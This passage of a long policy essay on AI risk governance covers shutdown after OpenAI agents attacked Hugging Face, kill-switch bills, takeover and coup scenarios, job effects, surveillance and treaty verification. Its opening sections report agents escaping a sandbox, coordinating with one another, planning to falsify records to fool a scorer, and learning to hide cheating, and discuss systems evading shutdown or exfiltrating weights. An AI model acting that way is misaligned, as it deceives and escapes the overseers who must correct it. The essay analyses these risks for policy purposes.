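In July, detection took far too long, but disconnecting the models and shutting them down worked because OpenAI ran them on computers it controlled. Some agents that lost access to Hugging Face simply waited or told the others. The incident is therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to shut down a system that was trying to stay on.

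Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut power to a data centre both quickly and lawfully. The realistic way to compel an unwilling company is through the courts. In two recent events, data centres that lost grid power kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building among the many that could run a model. If the system can move to new computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't stop it.

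Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a single powerful model runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one machine would not shut it down. Developers are therefore building several layers of controls that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut off the resources they use.

Some members of Congress want to make this a legal duty. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the German broadcaster DW, the "switch" would be a set of technical steps for disabling or slowing down a system. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, unlike the voluntary White House accord of September, would carry fines of up to $20 million a day. Lieu points out that the government had no emergency procedure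 in June, so it had to improvise when it used export control powers against Anthropic's models.

In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen call an AI kill switch bad policy inspired by science fiction. A badly designed switch could be dangerous. Once hospitals and power companies depend on a model, anyone who hacked its switch could disrupt all of them at once. That is a good reason to protect the switch and to offer milder options, such as cutting off only the agent's internet access, but a weaker reason to have no shutdown procedure.

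The AI researcher Paul Christiano also argued in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026 that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He expects future AI systems to be better than people at hacking, politics and persuasion, robotics, and weapons design. A system with these skills could deceive or win over the people who would have to order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues likewise warn that a capable system could falsify its monitoring records so that nobody would conclude anything was wrong.

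International isolation would be harder still. Foreign governments and network companies would have to agree that the danger was real and then act within hours, perhaps against a data centre their own economy relied on. Bombing the data centre would risk a war. Shutdown is most likely to work while every copy of the system is on computers the developer controls. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights from thieves also make it harder for a system to send its own weights somewhere else.

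### Learned cheating or the start of a takeover?

Christiano helped invent one of the training methods behind ChatGPT, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke only for himself in the lectures. He defines an AI takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with people no longer able to stop them. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

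In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a view of people as obstacles. He traces the danger to training that rewards high scores, which produces models that increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat less visibly.

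Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, an American magazine on technology and the environment, explain the same events without any ambition on the model's part. They say they have no special knowledge of AI. They argue that the agents repeated tactics that training had rewarded, many of which human hackers have used for decades. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, and had switched off its usual safeguards. The writers compare such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails. They find no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

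Much of this fits the companies' own evidence. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training and that training had reinforced it. The tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. In METR's transcripts, the agents that planned to falsify records wrote about fooling the automatic scorer but never people.

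But a learned habit can still be dangerous, and Christiano also blames training. The two sides disagree mainly about how far the habit will spread as models improve. Several kinds of evidence could help settle this:

- If impossible tasks and missing safeguards were the cause, break-ins should become rare once agents have tasks they can solve, a way to give up, and normal safeguards. Frequent break-ins under those conditions would support Christiano.
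- Developers could announce to agents in a secure test that they will be shut down before finishing. Agents that interfered with the shutdown would be much closer to a takeover attempt than agents that cheated on a score.
- After training a model not to cheat, outside researchers could test it in situations its developer had not used. If it cheated only where its developer was not looking, the training would have hidden the problem without solving it.

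METR's inquiry could not settle how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because its agreed scope excluded these questions.

Whichever explanation is right, a barrier has to work against every agent that tests it. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and that their attempts are independent. With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and a message board then lets the others follow. If better behaviour made each agent 100 times less likely to get out, the chance would fall to about 1%, but with a million such agents it would be back at 63%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because copies of one model will often try the same things. But the example shows why neither a good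 barrier nor good behaviour remains enough as companies run more agents.

Agents also need access to systems outside their barriers to do most useful work. To maintain a company's servers, an agent needs the passwords, and to manage a hospital's appointments, it must be able to change the records. Monitoring can catch some mistakes and limited permissions can reduce the damage, but within those permissions, safety depends on how the agent behaves.

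## Harms from permitted use and from the measures themselves

Permitted use of AI can also do harm. An accounting firm that buys a chatbot subscription and hires two trainees instead of four breaks no law, but the two people it would otherwise have hired lose out and may never know it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for many American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

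Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and absent where they mostly use it as an aid.

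Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the 19% is not an estimate of what AI caused. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, particularly education. A direct comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shows a gap of about 18 percentage points for young workers, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves it to nine. The gap is also wider in the ADP payroll sample than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP data but only two in a large government survey, and a two-point gap could be due to chance.

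*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes remote work as a rival explanation. Supervising and teaching beginners is harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are largely those AI can help with, and rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. A study that looks only at AI could therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

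Lambert and Schindler use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analyze exposure to AI and to remote work separately, high exposure to either predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analyze both together, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often disappears. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* also reports that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

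Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their own data, and the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and advertisements.

Results from other countries are mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall in full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations, while an EU agency found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that in Canada the hiring rate for young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4%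 to 3.3%) than in the jobs most vulnerable to it (from 3.2% to 3%).

AI probably explains part of the American gap, but the 19% figure likely overstates its share. Data on firms' use of AI would be better evidence, although early adopters also differ from other firms.

### Policies for beginners

No barrier around a model prevents this harm. Refusals would help only if the model declined ordinary bookkeeping. Better security would protect the product the employer is paying for. Export controls do not apply when the seller and buyer are in the same country.

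The right remedy depends partly on the cause. If the cause is remote work, employers can bring beginners into the office more often and give them mentors. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which one office day a month raised productivity compared with fully remote work. They think more dramatic policies would be needed if the cause is AI.

A subsidy for hiring and training beginners could help in either case, because both explanations make beginners less attractive to employers. An older argument for a subsidy is that firms pay to train beginners but other employers can later hire them away, so firms tend to take on fewer beginners than would be best for society.

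Such a subsidy would be expensive because most of the money would go to jobs that would exist anyway. If it closed the whole 19% gap, the government would subsidize 100 jobs to gain 19, or more than five for each additional job. Unemployment benefits and lower taxes on wages could reach more people, but benefits do not provide the experience of a first job.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary use of AI could eventually cost people their influence over society altogether. They start from the idea that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

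1. AI becomes cheaper than people for more and more kinds of work. Companies that keep employing people lose business to those that do not.
2. Wages become a smaller part of all income. Most people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies. They also need fewer officials, police officers and soldiers.
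4. A government that can manage without its citizens' work and cooperation has less reason to educate them or seek their consent.
5. These losses reinforce one another. People with little money find it hard to campaign for a fairer share, and a government that does not depend on them can ignore the campaign.

None of these steps requires a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, so isolation, monitoring and shutdown would not address the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path that ends with people unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of this risk must be managed outside the AI systems, through how society adopts them and whether people's needs are met.

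Critics can challenge several of these steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while people are still better at many jobs, the first step stays incomplete. ADP payroll data show no general loss of jobs so far.

Governments also serve many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway's government gets large revenues from oil and still answers to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and many other governments that rely on oil revenue give their people little say. Whether voters keep their influence probably depends on how strong the courts, parties and free press are when the economic change comes.

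The argument is therefore a warning about a possible direction, and governments could check it against evidence. A long fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or in the share of tax that comes from workers, would probably appear before most of the political effects. Kulveit and colleagues call for research of this kind, along with regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence.

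### The case for watching everyone

Attempts to contain AI can also cause harm, especially if they require great power over other people. The best-known argument that such power may be necessary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

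His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need rare fissile material. In the imaginary world, secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and governments could not remove all the glass and batteries.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably solve conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or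 a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The case for surveillance is that the other measures are inadequate. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. Controls on materials fail when the materials are everywhere, and punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. If one person in a million is willing to die, there are 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion. States would therefore need surveillance to notice preparations for an attack and intervene in time.

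Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. States would also need strong global governance, because an attack from one country without such policing could kill people everywhere.

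Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says that he discusses almost none of the disadvantages of surveillance. His argument is therefore conditional, and the possibility of a black ball is not enough to justify the Panopticon.

False alarms are one disadvantage. If the system caught all 8,000 attackers but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after several cities were lost, the public would accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for each real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

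*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions Bostrom's premises, because few people want to cause a global catastrophe and it is not clear that technology has to keep advancing. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that surveillance could create more attackers, since totalitarian rule can make its victims want to destroy everything. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, which is weak evidence of how often this happens. He proposes mapping dangerous technologies before anyone develops them and working against totalitarian movements, in addition to Bostrom's proposals.

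A more basic objection is that a government able to stop every secret plot could also stop every opposition movement. Bostrom's Panopticon includes checks on the officers who watch the recordings, but somebody has to control those checks. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition, which includes the permanent ruin of humanity's potential.

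Surveillance should be judged by comparing the risk it removes with the risk it creates. Suppose it cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2%. It would still not be worthwhile if it created more than an 8% chance of an equally terrible permanent dictatorship. Nobody can estimate either number well, so confidence either way is hard to justify.

### AI-enabled coups

Advanced AI could make a dictatorship easier to establish, even without universal surveillance. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. They think that the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

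Today, every ruler needs other people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet troops did not carry out plans to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with future AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They identify three ways in which it could remove this protection:

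- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve an institution, and later users might not detect this.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan and gain power before anyone else could respond.

Secrecy makes all three more dangerous. If only a dozen people know what a model can do, a plotter has to persuade or deceive only them, and outsiders cannot prepare a defence. Sole access can arise when one developer gets far ahead of the others, or when a project's leaders keep its best system to themselves. Strict security against foreign spies could add to the danger by reducing the number of employees who can see how colleagues are using a model.

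No one has yet staged a coup in this way, and the analysis depends on AI becoming much more capable than it is now. Some of the safeguards would be useful in any case. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, increase oversight of frontier projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If one supplier's model had a secret loyalty, the other suppliers' models might still work as intended.

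A plotter may also lose control of the coup to the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI with that power and cannot easily use people to check it. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power for itself.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The CFA Institute (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the biggest future risk is a few companies capturing information through proprietary systems. He expects AI assistants to determine much of what people read and hear, and every model has biases, as every newspaper does. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he considers it arrogant to think that only a few people are capable of controlling AI.

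LeCun's remedy is federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without handing over their data. This would give more countries and companies a share in the result, but would not by itself stop anyone from misusing the model. LeCun is promoting a project of this kind, so he has an interest in the argument. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, already influences what billions of people see online, likewise wrote in a manifesto that the biggest risk is one government or entity with too much power over AI, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports.

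LeCun dismisses most warnings about catastrophic misuse, but his concern about central control does not depend on those warnings being wrong. Misuse and central control can both be real dangers, and a measure that reduces one may increase the other. Suppose that several independent groups hold the most capable model. Each has a 5% chance per year of losing it to criminals. If one group attempts a coup, each of the others has a 50% chance of being able and willing to stop it.

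| Groups with the model | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance that nobody stops an attempted coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.2% |

*Invented inputs. The calculation assumes that the groups act independently and that no outsider can stop the coup.*

The first few additional groups provide most of the protection against a coup, but each added group raises the risk of theft. In this example, there is a good case for three to five groups and little case for one or ten. The protection against a coup disappears if one government controls all the groups. The risk of theft could be lower if some groups used the model through a supervised service instead of holding copies of the weights.

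Measures also differ in how much power they give whoever runs them. Repairing software gives nobody power over anyone else, and a DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order gains almost none. A developer that limits a model's release keeps an ability that others lack and chooses which defenders may use it. A list of forbidden words for chatbots lets officials silence their critics, and universal surveillance would give them power over nearly everything.

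This is a good reason to prefer narrow measures wherever they are enough. Bostrom himself suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, which would reduce one danger without cameras in every home. *All Watched Over* (2026) rejects the idea that powerful AI must lead to central control, and leaves it to people and their legislators to weigh safety against efficiency and personal freedom. The hardest case would be a weapon that anyone could make from common materials, because no narrow measure would stop it. Governments would then have to choose, probably in a hurry and after an attack, between two dangers that may both be irreversible.

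## Agreements with inspection

A government can enforce a rule only where it has power, and a company only on its own computers. An agreement between states could apply a rule more widely, because each government would enforce it with its own police and courts. It could also give foreigners the right to inspect places that otherwise only spies could see.

An agreement could also change a country's reasons for hurrying. In Tan's model of the AI race, each country deploys first because it expects its rival to do so otherwise. In the earlier example with a prize of 50, that meant accepting an average loss of 26 to avoid one of 50. Suppose both countries have promised to wait, and let c be the chance that the rival cheats and deploys. The average loss from waiting is then 50c, which is less than 26 as long as c is below 52%.

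Inspection would therefore not have to be perfect. But if the prize were 90, deploying first would bring an average loss of only 6, and a country would keep its promise only if c were below 12%. Inspection has to improve as the prize grows. The tolerable risk is probably lower than calculated here, because the calculation leaves out what a successful cheat might do to the country it deceived.

### Three arms control regimes

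#### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They may still produce nuclear fuel if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that none of it goes into bombs. The method is essentially bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

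Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a nuclear plant operator's figures with their own measurements. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measuring error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. Comparing figures cannot detect a theft smaller than the error, so inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect whether anybody moves material between visits.

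South Africa is a clear success. It built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then worked through years of operating records and found no sign of missing material. The best-known failure is Iraq, where inspectors visited declared sites in the 1980s while a secret weapons programme continued in places they had no right to enter. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

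#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons whose ingredients ordinary factories also use. Governments declare their stocks and the plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared sites. The rules are strictest for nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and lighter for common industrial chemicals.

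By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

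Any member of the convention may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. This right is the convention's strongest check, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no government has ever used it.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

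The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed germ weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

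Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that visits would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defence research. The ban has no recorded success comparable to those of the other two treaties. No government now openly claims a right to germ weapons, and the ban may have discouraged some from making them, but nobody can check whether it did.

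### Detection and disclosure

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that how easily a treaty can control a technology depends on two properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. If a weapons plant looks like a fertiliser plant, inspectors have to go inside. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others, so governments fear spying.

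Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in the "dead zone" if it is highly integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. In that zone, an inspection good enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. They tested the theory on 24 military technologies over 29 periods, and some of the technologies changed zones. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviets used the same rockets and launch pads for warheads and spacecraft. By the early 1970s military missiles were kept in underground silos, which distinguished them from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

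| Technology | Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | Low | Limits, with various checks |
| Nuclear | No | Low | Intrusive inspection |
| Chemical | No | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Intrusive inspection |
| Biological since 1953 | No | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Ban without inspection |
| AI (a forecast) | No | Becoming high in both | Vaynman and Volpe expect no workable limits |

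The table also shows a weakness of the theory. Chemical and biological technology have the same ratings, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biology in the dead zone. Something else must explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. Quantity may be part of the reason, because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a germ culture can start from a vial. Timing probably mattered too, since diplomats wrote the biological treaty when Moscow refused foreign inspectors and finished the chemical one after the Cold War. If timing did matter, better relations can make inspection possible for a technology that once seemed impossible to inspect.

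Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, which states will not show each other. They suggest agreements that limit behaviour instead of capabilities, but acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

The study's forecast concerns military uses of AI. The study left out components such as microprocessors, so it does not test a rule about chips. If a limit applied to every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would need to know the size of each run but not whether the model was military or civilian. But such a rule would also forbid large civilian projects, and inspectors would still have to enter data centres that hold commercial and military secrets.

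### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal of this kind is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and a halt that would last until people know how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The agreement would therefore eventually have to cover the whole world.

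The limits on training depend on the total number of calculations:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and the European threshold for systemic risk is ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but most developers could not train their next models.

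To enforce the limits, governments would search for existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

This margin would not last if researchers kept improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do in ten weeks what had first required five years. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance general AI or make violations harder to detect. American law offers a precedent by treating nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created,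 but AI research today is far more open than bomb design ever was.

The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually disrupt their project. Disruption is also the last resort in MAIM, but here it would follow a broken agreement instead of a guess about a rival's intentions. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures.

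### Which checks exist

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, some borrowed from other fields and others not yet ready to use. The table shows how far along several of them are.

| Check | State of development |
|---|---|
| Protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering, signed statements from employees | Usable now |
| Auditors stationed inside AI companies | New for AI, but American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
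| AI that reads a company's code and reports forbidden research | Similar tools find software bugs; inspectors would also need proof that they see all the code |
| Proof of which data went into a model | Early research |
| Chips that run only approved models | Not reliable yet; similar locks on films and music have a poor record |
| Finding every small group of chips | No known method |

The methods that work now mostly depend on people telling inspectors what they know. An American scheme against financial fraud offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so investigators could realistically interview many of them.

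But a forbidden experiment can be small. According to an analysis that Scher cites, developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips. That would make the team easier to catch, especially if inspectors checked large permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods.

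Automating AI research could make secret projects harder to detect. Today such a project needs scarce experts, who may have doubts and tell outsiders about it. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the project would need only chips, and there might be no one inside willing to report it.

#### Chips that report on themselves

Several researchers want to build inspection into the hardware. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed security features that could report how AI chips are used or disable chips without a valid licence. James Petrie and colleagues proposed a related design in 2025 called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and check whether the chip's work followed agreed rules. Like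 the unit that Gomes wants in AI chips, the processor could confirm the size of a training run without revealing the model.

This would directly address the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because an inspector would learn little beyond whether a company had kept the rule. But the chips' owner has a motive to cheat and keeps them in its own building. A state could try to open the case or fake the reports. Both sides would also suspect the chip's designer of leaving a backdoor, as Beijing already suspects Nvidia of doing.

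Scher and colleagues consider such technology too immature to rely on. They want inspectors to have physical access at first and to hand work over to the chips as the chips prove trustworthy. Even a perfect reporting unit would not help with the millions of chips already made without one.

### Secret data centres

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and the nuclear bookkeeping example shows why. At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. Even if governments accounted for 99% of them, 220,000 would be missing, about a third of the estimated number that smugglers had brought into China by then. 1,000 of them could reach the 10^24 limit in about a month, using no more electricity than an ordinary factory.

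Larger projects are harder to hide. Somebody who gathered all 220,000 missing chips in one place could train a model at 100 times the limit in two weeks, but would need a building with the power supply of a small city, which satellites and electricity records could reveal. An agreement could therefore probably stop a violator from secretly competing at today's frontier, but it would be much less reliable against small projects that improve methods.

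Whistleblowers are less dependable than simple arithmetic suggests. If each of 200 people on a secret project had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 87%. Yet Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, employed far more than 200 people for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected. Many workers did not know the purpose of their work, and those who did lived in a police state. Relying on whistleblowers would work better in California than at a closed Chinese or Russian military site, so Americans have reason to worry that a treaty would constrain them more than China or Russia.

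Detecting a violation is also not enough to stop it. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite photographs pointed to hidden waste sites. North Korea refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but the governments they warned could not agree on a response that worked.

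Agreements therefore depend on the measures they are supposed to replace. Inspectors need intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. They also need good security, because they would hold a list of every data centre and a library of companies' code, both worth stealing. And a violator has to believe that somebody will impose sanctions or take harsher action. In turn, an agreement gives intelligence agencies a rule for judging what they find, and gives other governments a better reason to help enforce it when one side breaks it.

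### What a halt would cost

Even an agreement that worked perfectly could be a mistake, because models above the limit might help to find medicines or repair software, and a halt lasting decades would deny those benefits to people who are ill or poor now. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. Their draft would allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which is close to many experts' estimates, would justify far more than a delay.

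The argument depends on that figure. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 will see a huge, certain loss for a small gain, and no inspection regime can settle that disagreement. A less ambitious treaty, such as one requiring outside tests before the largest training runs, would sacrifice much less and might attract people on both sides, but it would rely more on the testers' judgement.

Monitoring chips and researchers would also give governments new powers. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. They propose sharing control between countries and defining authority narrowly. These safeguards would help in countries with independent courts, but a government that already watches its scientists would gain another legal reason to do so.

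### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Actual diplomacy is far from agreements with inspection. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents and a dialogue about "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

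The gaps are practical. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on when to inform the other country, for example when an AI agent breaks into foreign websites. The attack on Hugging Face shows how slow this could be, since OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents.

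Before travelling to China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also cover ways to test advanced models and keep people in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the main result was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

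This is the kind of agreement on behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe recommend, and it has the weakness they describe. Neither country can easily check whether a person made a decision or only approved a machine's choice in a few seconds. The promise also does not limit what either side builds.

At the same summit of Pacific countries, Trump opposed any global regulation of AI and said the United States would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be near the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. The two presidents have another chance to go further in December,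 when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

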